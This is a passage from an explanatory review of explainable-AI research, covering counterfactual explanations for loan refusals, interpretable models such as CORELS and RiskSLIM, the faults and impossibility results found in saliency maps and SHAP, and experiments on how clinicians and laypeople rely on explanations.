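Flipsets list changes that would lead the model to approve someone, and these are not always good advice. Ustun and colleagues computed one for a 28-year-old that included falling 60 to 89 days behind on a payment, because their list of permitted changes allowed it. Someone who follows a flipset can also be refused again if another input changes in the meantime or the lender updates its model. Lenders may also worry that people will pool their flipsets to reconstruct the formula. The researchers mention a crowdsourced attempt to reconstruct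 the formula behind the SCHUFA score.

Another difficulty is that changing one input often changes others. In the flipset above, the applicant has to earn 500 euros more. If the applicant does this by changing employers, the time in the job drops to zero, the score is 300 + 250 + 0 − 120 = 430, and the application is refused again. The new job would have to pay 700 euros more.

Karimi and colleagues deal with this by searching for actions and calculating their consequences before scoring the result:

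minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x after A) ≠ h(x)

*A* is a set of actions and *h* is the lender's decision. To work out "*x* after *A*", the program needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how some inputs affect others. It first uses the equations to infer what is particular to this person, such as higher savings than their salary would predict. It then makes the proposed change and recalculates everything that depends on it.

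Accounting for how one change affects other factors can also make the advice easier to follow. In one example, a person has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual, the person needs a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

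The researchers also compared the two approaches on 50 people whom a model trained on German credit data had rejected. The changes recommended by earlier methods were on average 39% more burdensome for one type of model and 65% more burdensome for another. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the earlier method, but under the causal method he could apply the following year for a loan $800 smaller. The causal method was certain to do at least as well, because it minimises the burden under the same causal model used to judge the results. The size of the difference depends on equations that the researchers estimated from the data and on how they weighed a year of waiting against dollars of credit.

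Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that an applicant looking for a mistake in the file does not need one. They are right about mistakes, since removing a stranger's missed payment from the file does not change the applicant's salary. But a lender that tells people how to qualify next time should at least check whether changing jobs would defeat its advice.

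### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin considers all of this effort misdirected when the decision has serious consequences. A post-hoc explanation, she argues, cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, one could throw away the black box and use the explanation. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody can tell which ones. (This applies to explanations that imitate a model, as LIME's do. A counterfactual can be exactly right about the one change it describes.)

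She also argues that people who work with a black box cannot correct it sensibly. COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Many judges may not know this, and those who do cannot tell how much to adjust the score. Long questionnaires also lead to typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain at least one error.

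Her alternative for COMPAS is a model with three rules, found by a program called CORELS in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

The model predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules. Rudin reports that its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on the same data. The first rule is harsh, since it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but a defendant can read it and a lawyer can challenge it in court.

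CORELS searches for the rule list that minimizes the share of people misclassified plus a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The search took less than a minute.

A similar method, RiskSLIM, produces sparse scorecards, which have only a few inputs and whole-number points. It chooses points *b* between −10 and 10 that minimise

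(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

RiskSLIM minimises the sum of two parts. The first is the usual error measure for predicting yes or no, with *y* equal to 1 or −1, and the second penalises every additional input. One scorecard made this way has five yes-or-no questions about age and arrests, each worth one point or minus one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years of release, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. Requiring the points to be whole numbers makes the problem much harder to solve, but RiskSLIM can handle a moderate number of inputs in a few minutes.

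The invented lender could easily convert its original formula into such a scorecard. Dropping the starting 300 and dividing by 20 leaves 5 points per thousand euros of income, 1 point per year in the job and −3 points per missed payment, with a pass mark of 7.5. The applicant scores 10 + 1 − 6 = 5, which is below the pass mark.

Additive models give up some of this simplicity for accuracy. They replace each fixed weight with a curve:

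score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(years in the job) + f₃(missed payments)

The second missed payment can then carry a larger penalty than the first, and an extra year can matter less after ten years in the job. A reader can plot each curve and check whether it makes sense. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. The newer model's 40-point penalty would appear in one such term, a small table of missed payments against years in the job. The pneumonia model that exposed the misleading asthma pattern was of this type.

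In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a special prize. Rudin writes that black boxes were no more accurate on FICO's data.

Rudin argues that this may happen often because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. A readable model also helps people find faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while understanding the results and correcting the records brought much larger gains.

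### How much accuracy readable models lose

Later comparisons on tabular data (rows and columns, like a lender's records) largely support Rudin, though the interpretable models that come closest to black boxes in accuracy are not very readable. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested several models on 24 real-world datasets, including credit, health and marketing data. The models included LightGBM and XGBoost, which are black boxes that combine many decision trees. They also included the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model with some pairs of inputs, and RuleFit, a weighted list of if-then rules.

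The accuracy measure is AUC. For loans, it is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Average AUC | Parts to inspect | Seconds to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 | 8.0 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 | 21.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 | 7.8 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 | 126.4 |

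The tuning times also cover 16 artificial datasets. EBM ranks 14 fewer pairs correctly per 10,000 than LightGBM, a difference few lenders would notice. RuleFit ranks 91 fewer correctly. A large bank might well care about that, but a court deciding on bail could reasonably accept it in return for rules a defendant can read.

Nobody can follow an EBM calculation with 2,278 table entries, even if each applicant uses only a few of them. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that a linear model with hundreds or thousands of relevant inputs is not interpretable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, also finds EBM hard to interpret, because its curves are often so jagged that experts cannot check them against what they know. Koike limited the terms for pairs of inputs to smooth, simple shapes. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard additive model and nearly as accurate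 as models with unrestricted pairs.

The comparison also leaves out some of the strongest competitors. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 carefully selected datasets. Combining many tuned versions of each model gave neural networks the best average results. Foundation models, pretrained on many other tables, led on small datasets, and mixtures of different models did better still. The gap between a readable model and the best black box may therefore be wider than Krishnamoorthy's table suggests. Researchers are trying to narrow it by using foundation models to build readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 system that estimates all the curves of an additive model in a single step.

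Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Photographs are an example, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and reports that they are roughly as accurate as the black-box models they are based on. These networks show which examples affected the decision, but a person still cannot follow how they measure similarity.

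Companies have a commercial reason to prefer black boxes, since it is hard to charge per use for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin therefore proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would take little computing for a lender with tabular data, since tuning the EBM took only 21 seconds. Paying an analyst to prepare the data and judge whether the curves make sense would cost more.

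## Faults found in the explanation methods, 2018 to 2026

A lender that keeps a black-box model needs to know whether the explanations in its letters are faithful to that model. Starting in 2018, researchers examined the popular explanation methods, first with experiments and later with mathematical proofs, and found serious faults in most of them.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

Programs often explain an image classifier's answer with a saliency map, a copy of the image that highlights the pixels thought to have mattered. People tended to judge these maps by eye, so a map seemed right if it highlighted the bird when the classifier answered "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all.

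"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) describes two tests of maps that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's output. The first test replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different. The second test shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network was no more accurate than chance on new pictures. If a map stays the same after the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans are shuffled and the network is retrained, the map contains no information about how scans relate to diagnoses.

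The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which is calculated for each pixel, and GradCAM, which works with larger regions of the picture. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture without a trained model.

Once the top layers were randomized, the signed pixel values from a third method, Integrated Gradients, were unrelated to the original ranking, but the outline of the bird stayed visible as several more layers were randomized. The method multiplies a kind of average gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

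Developers of new methods adopted the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered an existing method so that the shape of a handwritten 3 no longer showed through when the network had learned from random data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the random-weights test on a new type of image model, and took the result as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map that depends on the model's weights can still highlight the wrong pixels.

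### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had received two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

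Even the invented lender's original formula can produce a contradiction like this.

| Input | Gradient: effect of one more unit | SHAP: distance from the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousand euros) | +100 | −50 |
| Years in the job | +20 | −60 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −90 |

Ranked by size, income comes first in the gradient column and last in the SHAP column. Its signs also differ, but both columns are correct, because earning more would help this applicant and earning less than average has hurt them. The gradient also depends on units. If the lender recorded income in euros, the 100 would become 0.1 and income would rank last.

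Krishna and colleagues measured how often this happens with real data. One of their measures is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (inputs in both top-k lists) / k

For the two columns above and k = 2, the only input in both lists is missed payments, so the agreement is 1/2. A stricter measure that counts only inputs with the same rank in both lists gives zero.

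One study compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data about 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite order for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs rather than seven. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

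Some of this disagreement is harmless, as in the table, because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. The two pairs disagreed with each other because the first measures sensitivity to small changes, while the second measures something closer to a contribution. But the practitioners wanted one list of the factors that mattered, and nothing in the output showed them this difference.

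Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 other people, about half of them academics, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement involving SHAP, they chose SHAP two-thirds of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third amounted to saying that one explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is dangerous here because someone who expects earlier offences to matter most will prefer the explanation that lists them first, even if the model relied on age or race.

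Fourteen participants had run into disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules for picking a method, five had no way of deciding, and two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. These numbers are small, but the 25 interviews produced similar findings.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare engineers some confusion but would not make the explanations more faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

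### Income and the tax paid on it

A single method can also produce conflicting explanations. Suppose a lender's file contains income and tax paid, and tax always moves exactly with income, but the model uses only income. Its score is the applicant's income minus the average income, and one applicant is one unit above average on both inputs.

To calculate SHAP values, software has to fill in the inputs still missing at each step, commonly in one of two ways. The interventional method draws the missing inputs from the whole population, ignoring any link with the known ones. The conditional method draws them only from people who share the known values.

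| What the lender knows | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Tax only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the lender knows just the tax. In the conditional version, high tax reveals high income, so the expected score is 1. Averaged over the two possible orders, the shares are:

- Interventional: income gets ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and tax gets ½ × (0 + 0) = 0.
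- Conditional: income gets ½ × (1 + 0) = ½ and tax gets ½ × (1 + 0) = ½.

Both answers are correct by their own definitions. The interventional version shows that a typing error in the tax figure could not have changed the score. But it does this by running the model on high incomes paired with average tax bills, a combination no real person has. The conditional version gives half the credit to an input the model doesn't use. An auditor might still want it, because it shows that the score carries information about tax, and the same calculation would work for a protected characteristic that the lender had deleted from the model.

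If the lender then retrains and gets a model that uses only tax, every real applicant receives the same score as before, but the interventional shares swap to 0 for income and 1 for tax. A refused applicant with low income and low tax would get a letter giving income as the reason before the retraining and tax after it, even though the lender's decisions had not changed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this problem has no complete solution. When inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable when an equally good model replaces it, and order every pair of inputs. The researchers verified the four-line core proof in the proof-checking language Lean. In the example, a stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the two models or treat income and tax as tied. A tie seems the most honest choice for a refusal letter, which could name "income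 and the tax paid on it" as a single reason.

### Attributions no better than a guess

Applicants are likely to read a negative share for income as advice to earn more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this reading can be no more reliable than random guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

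Two models that use only income show the difficulty. The baseline is someone who earns 3,000 euros a month.

| Monthly income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 (the applicant) | 400 | 400 |
| €2,100 | 420 | 380 |
| €3,000 (the baseline) | 600 | 600 |
| Share given to income | −200 | −200 |

A raise of 100 euros would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Completeness forces the share to be 400 − 600 = −200 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from it which model the lender uses. Bilodeau and colleagues show that anyone can build such pairs for any applicant and any input, as long as the type of model is flexible enough to bend once or twice. Neural networks easily are. In their notation, any test based on the attribution alone satisfies

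specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects an effect that exists, and specificity is the rate at which it finds no effect when none exists. A coin toss reaches this limit, since it scores 0.5 on both.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they tested whether each method's explanations could be used to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably, and no method did well on the images. The networks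 were small, and the experiments did not include the tree-based models that are common on tabular data, so the results are worrying for lenders but do not apply to them directly.

Medical researchers have drawn the kind of conclusion that the theorem undermines. In a study of entry criteria for cancer trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Ruishan Liu and co-workers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A Shapley value of zero can also result when large effects in different places cancel out.

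Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. Suppose the output can never change more than *L* times as fast as the input. To find out whether a change of up to δ in one input can move the output by more than ε, an examiner tries *n* random values in that range. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

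1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, each query has a 40% chance of exposing the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply if several inputs may change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs. A refused borrower usually has an even narrower question, such as whether one fewer missed payment would have led to approval, and a single query can answer it.

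### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) apply a less demanding test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asking whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond its prediction.

Imagine that the applicant writes down every model the lender might be using, a collection called F. After learning the score, the applicant can cross out all models that would have given a different one. After reading the explanation, the applicant can also cross out those that would have come with a different explanation. In symbols, for an applicant *x₀* and the lender's real model *f*:

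F(predict) = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F(explain) = all g in F(predict) that also fit the explanation at x₀

Ruling out a few models does not by itself make an explanation informative, because the remaining ones might still allow every possible pattern of decisions. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of other people. The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, the models in F(explain) can produce fewer combinations of scores for that sample than the models in F(predict).

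If the applicant knows that the lender uses a linear formula, no explanation can be more informative than the gradient, which consists of the three weights 100, 20 and −60. From these weights and the score of 400, the applicant can calculate the constant, 400 − 200 − 20 + 120 = 300, and then anybody's score.

This fails if the formula can contain ripples. A ripple one point high makes no practical difference to the scores, but if it is narrow enough its slope can take any value, so the gradient at the applicant's position does not show the trend. The general proof works the same way. Any model that gives the right score can be bent in a tiny area around the applicant until it has the required gradient, and left unchanged everywhere else. Its predictions for the sampled people stay the same, so the explanation rules out none of those predictions.

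A counterfactual fails for a related reason. If the lender states that an income of 2,500 euros a month would have led to approval, the applicant knows the decision only at that point. An unrestricted model could still refuse someone who earns 2,510. If the lender can prove that the counterfactual is the nearest one, the model must refuse everyone closer to the applicant. Most software uses a search that does not guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual.

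Günther and colleagues also examined anchors, which are rules such as "applicants with at least two missed payments are refused", each reported with the percentage of cases that obey it.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions, even with a limit on their slope | The slope also cannot change too fast |
| SHAP (interventional) | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have limited depth |
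| Ordinary counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions | The trees have limited depth, or the slope has a limit and the letter gives the counterfactual's score |
| Provably nearest counterfactual | – | Already informative for these models |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |

The restriction on slopes is easy to use. Suppose the letter states that an income of 2,700 euros would have scored 470, and that income can change the score by at most 100 points per thousand euros. Lowering that income by 200 euros can then lower the score by at most 20 points, to the threshold of 450, so the applicant knows that 2,500 euros is enough if nothing else changes.

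Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. An unrestricted model can match each additional explanation by bending in another tiny area. The results hold even for SHAP on additive models, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly, if the curves describing those contributions can fluctuate without limit. SHAP also becomes uninformative for certain simple step-shaped models when two inputs always move together, for the reason the tax example illustrates.

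Under this definition, an explanation is informative only if it lets a reader rule out some possible models with certainty. An explanation that makes one model far more likely than another can still be uninformative, and Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. They think uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where a wrong hint wastes an hour of an engineer's time. A wrong hint can do more harm to someone who plans two years of saving around a letter from the bank. Passing the test also proves little, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny area around the applicant.

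### Restrictions, settings and stability

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept all these theorems, and their first reply is to restrict the model. A lender might require that the score never falls as income rises, which excludes model B. The lender then has to disclose this requirement, because the applicant can infer from it, but not from the share of −200, that a raise won't lower the score. With this reply, the defenders also concede a good deal to Rudin, since if explanations work only for models that are already simple, a lender may as well use one that people can read. However, a restricted model isn't necessarily a readable one. A large neural network whose slopes have a limit can support reliable explanations even though nobody can follow its calculation.

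A second reply is to disclose the settings. The tax example is no longer a contradiction once the letter states which version of the Shapley method the lender used. Stating the baseline or the measure of distance resolves similar contradictions. A third reply is to test for stability by generating explanations for similar people and checking whether they agree.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) combine these replies in a short document stating what readers may conclude. Their example is a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in the bank, whose refusal letter recommends a balance of 14,000. If she saves 5,000 a year, she will reach that balance at 34. She is assuming that the advice will still hold then and that saving more than necessary will not count against her, but an ordinary counterfactual explanation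 guarantees neither.

To write a card, the lender looks for a region around the counterfactual in which the model approves everyone. Günther and colleagues built a card for a decision tree trained on German credit records. The applicant has no savings and would need 100 marks saved to be approved. According to the card, any larger amount would also be enough, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card also shows that the model refuses similar applicants under the age of 26.5 for the same reason. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative.

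For the invented lender, a card might read: "An income of 2,500 euros a month or more will be enough, provided you have been in your job for at least a year and have no more than two missed payments." This would warn the applicant against changing employers to get the raise.

A second card is for doctors who use a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, a plot showed the SHAP values for age rising with age, which suggested that older patients were at higher risk. Yet when Günther and colleagues changed only the age of one patient, the predicted risk fell as age rose. The SHAP values for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age, and the plot for age omits this. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes with age for the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age.

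Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether readers understand the cards. The loan card is plain enough, but the doctors' card requires some skill with graphs. The organisation that made the decision also supplies everything on the card. The owner of a biased model can make it produce innocent-looking explanations, and an applicant cannot tell. An auditor with access to the model could at least check that the region on the card is real.

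### Adapting to a decision and contesting it

A stable, accurate counterfactual helps someone who accepts the decision and wants a better one next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell hoped it would also help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that it seldom does. To contest a decision, they say, a person needs information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

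One ground for challenging a decision is a mistake in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would notice the mistake if the refusal letter named a required ratio that she already meets. But she might instead receive a true counterfactual about her savings, which would not reveal the mistake. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct is cheaper for the bank and more reliable.

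A person can also contest a decision on the ground that the model is accurate in general but wrong about them. In one medical example, a model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, but would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain little iron. However, Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, provided he knows enough medicine to see it.

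Counterfactuals look most promising for detecting discrimination, because "you would have got an interview if you were white" is strong evidence. But one counterfactual will rarely serve both a person who suspects discrimination and a person who wants to adapt, because the first needs to hear about things they mostly cannot change, such as race or sex, and the second about things they can, such as savings. The number of checks also grows quickly, because characteristics may need to be changed together. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Five yes-or-no characteristics have 31 combinations to check. The deployer also has a motive to pick the least damaging of the many true counterfactuals, because its interests oppose those of the person who suspects discrimination.

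If anything, their argument overstates how well these explanations can reveal discrimination. Many lenders leave race out of their models, so changing an applicant's race in a query would not change the result, even if the applicant's postcode had served as a proxy. The applicant could then be told, truthfully, that changing their race would have made no difference, which would seem to clear the lender.

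Feature attributions are also a weak basis for contesting a decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. The lender can concede that the explanation was poor and keep the decision. A counterfactual is better in this respect because anyone with access to the model can confirm the counterfactual by rerunning the model.

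Huang and Grote propose letting affected people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. A rejected job applicant could find out whether a personality test was the reason they weren't interviewed. This mattered to Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over such tests. The limit is necessary because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Most people would need advice on which questions to ask, so Huang and Grote also want case workers with legal and statistical knowledge to help them. That would cost far more than including a counterfactual in a decision letter, and they do not say how much expense would be acceptable.

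## Whether explanations help clinicians, operators and applicants, 2018 to 2026

A case worker who questions a lender's model and a doctor who sees a heat map next to a suggested diagnosis both still have to interpret what they are shown correctly. Psychologists and computer scientists have run controlled experiments on how people use such explanations. Typically, one group receives a model's advice, another receives the same advice with an explanation, and the researchers count how many decisions each group gets right.

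People can get a case right by accepting correct advice or by overriding wrong advice, so the share of correct decisions is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people accept correct advice and how often they replace wrong advice with the right answer. Explanations in ordinary language raised the first rate from 69.9% to 74.6%. The second rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the advice is correct in 80% of cases, these rates give an overall accuracy of 63.9% without explanations and 67.2% with them. Accuracy improves because people accept correct advice more often, even though they are no better at spotting bad advice.

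Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice. This defeats the purpose of human review, which is to catch the software's errors.

### A visible formula and an odd apartment

Rudin's readable models ought to make mistakes easier to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its prediction. Every version gave the same prediction for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

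Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate, because the model's estimates were better than their own.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, had the same result.

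The likely reason is that people busy with the formula overlooked the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the visible formula almost disappeared.

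The participants were members of the public with a few minutes' practice, but a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day may learn where it goes wrong. Rudin's argument also still holds for lawyers and auditors, who can study a formula at length. Staff who have two minutes per file may benefit more from a warning that the case is unusual than from the formula.

### Explanations of wrong advice

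Early experiments often found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these experiments the software was much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the software's help, and would have been right 87.0% of the time if they had always followed it. Anything that made them agree with the software more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood it.

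Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants who had the software's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Some also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted passage for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

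On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time without help, and the software was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% with an explanation added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy for correct recommendations and lowered it for wrong ones. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the software's mistakes and learned to distrust it.

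The researchers also analysed what participants wrote about their approach. Only 17 of them, or 5%, described using an explanation to check the software's reasoning. One wrote, "Marvin [the software] focuses on the wrong points at times." Another 29 used the highlighted passages to read the reviews faster.

As one remedy, Bansal and colleagues showed people an argument for the second-best answer whenever the software's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but doubting a recommendation helps only if they can work out the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

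Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations led participants to rely more on a model's predictions, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. This is some evidence for the earlier warning in *The Case Against Explainability* that a fluent explanation might persuade people to accept a decision they should contest.

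### Doctors and their software

Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

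An explanation might protect doctors by showing them that the software is relying on the wrong information. Sarah Jabbour and co-authors tested this in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients' breathing had failed because of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to AHRQ's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, the participants worked in 13 states and each saw six predictions, including three from a systematically biased model. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

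Half of the participants also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that participants were about 73% accurate without help. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not offset this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

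To benefit from that heat map, a doctor would have had to see that it highlighted bone, recall that bone thins with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A sentence such as "this prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but heat-map software cannot write one because it marks areas of an image without interpreting them.

Smaller experiments also found that most of the benefit comes from the advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nearly all sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their software explained its estimates by showing parts of similar training images.

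| Experiment | Measure | No help | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and co-authors, ordinary model | Correct diagnoses | About 73% | About 76% | About 77% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Correct readings | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

The last step was not statistically significant for the neurosurgeons or in Nicolson's study. The sonographers' results also varied widely, and some of them did worse with explanations than without. Those who did better tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped. Nothing known beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit. A hospital could therefore let its staff switch explanations on and off, though a study of ten people is too small to be conclusive.

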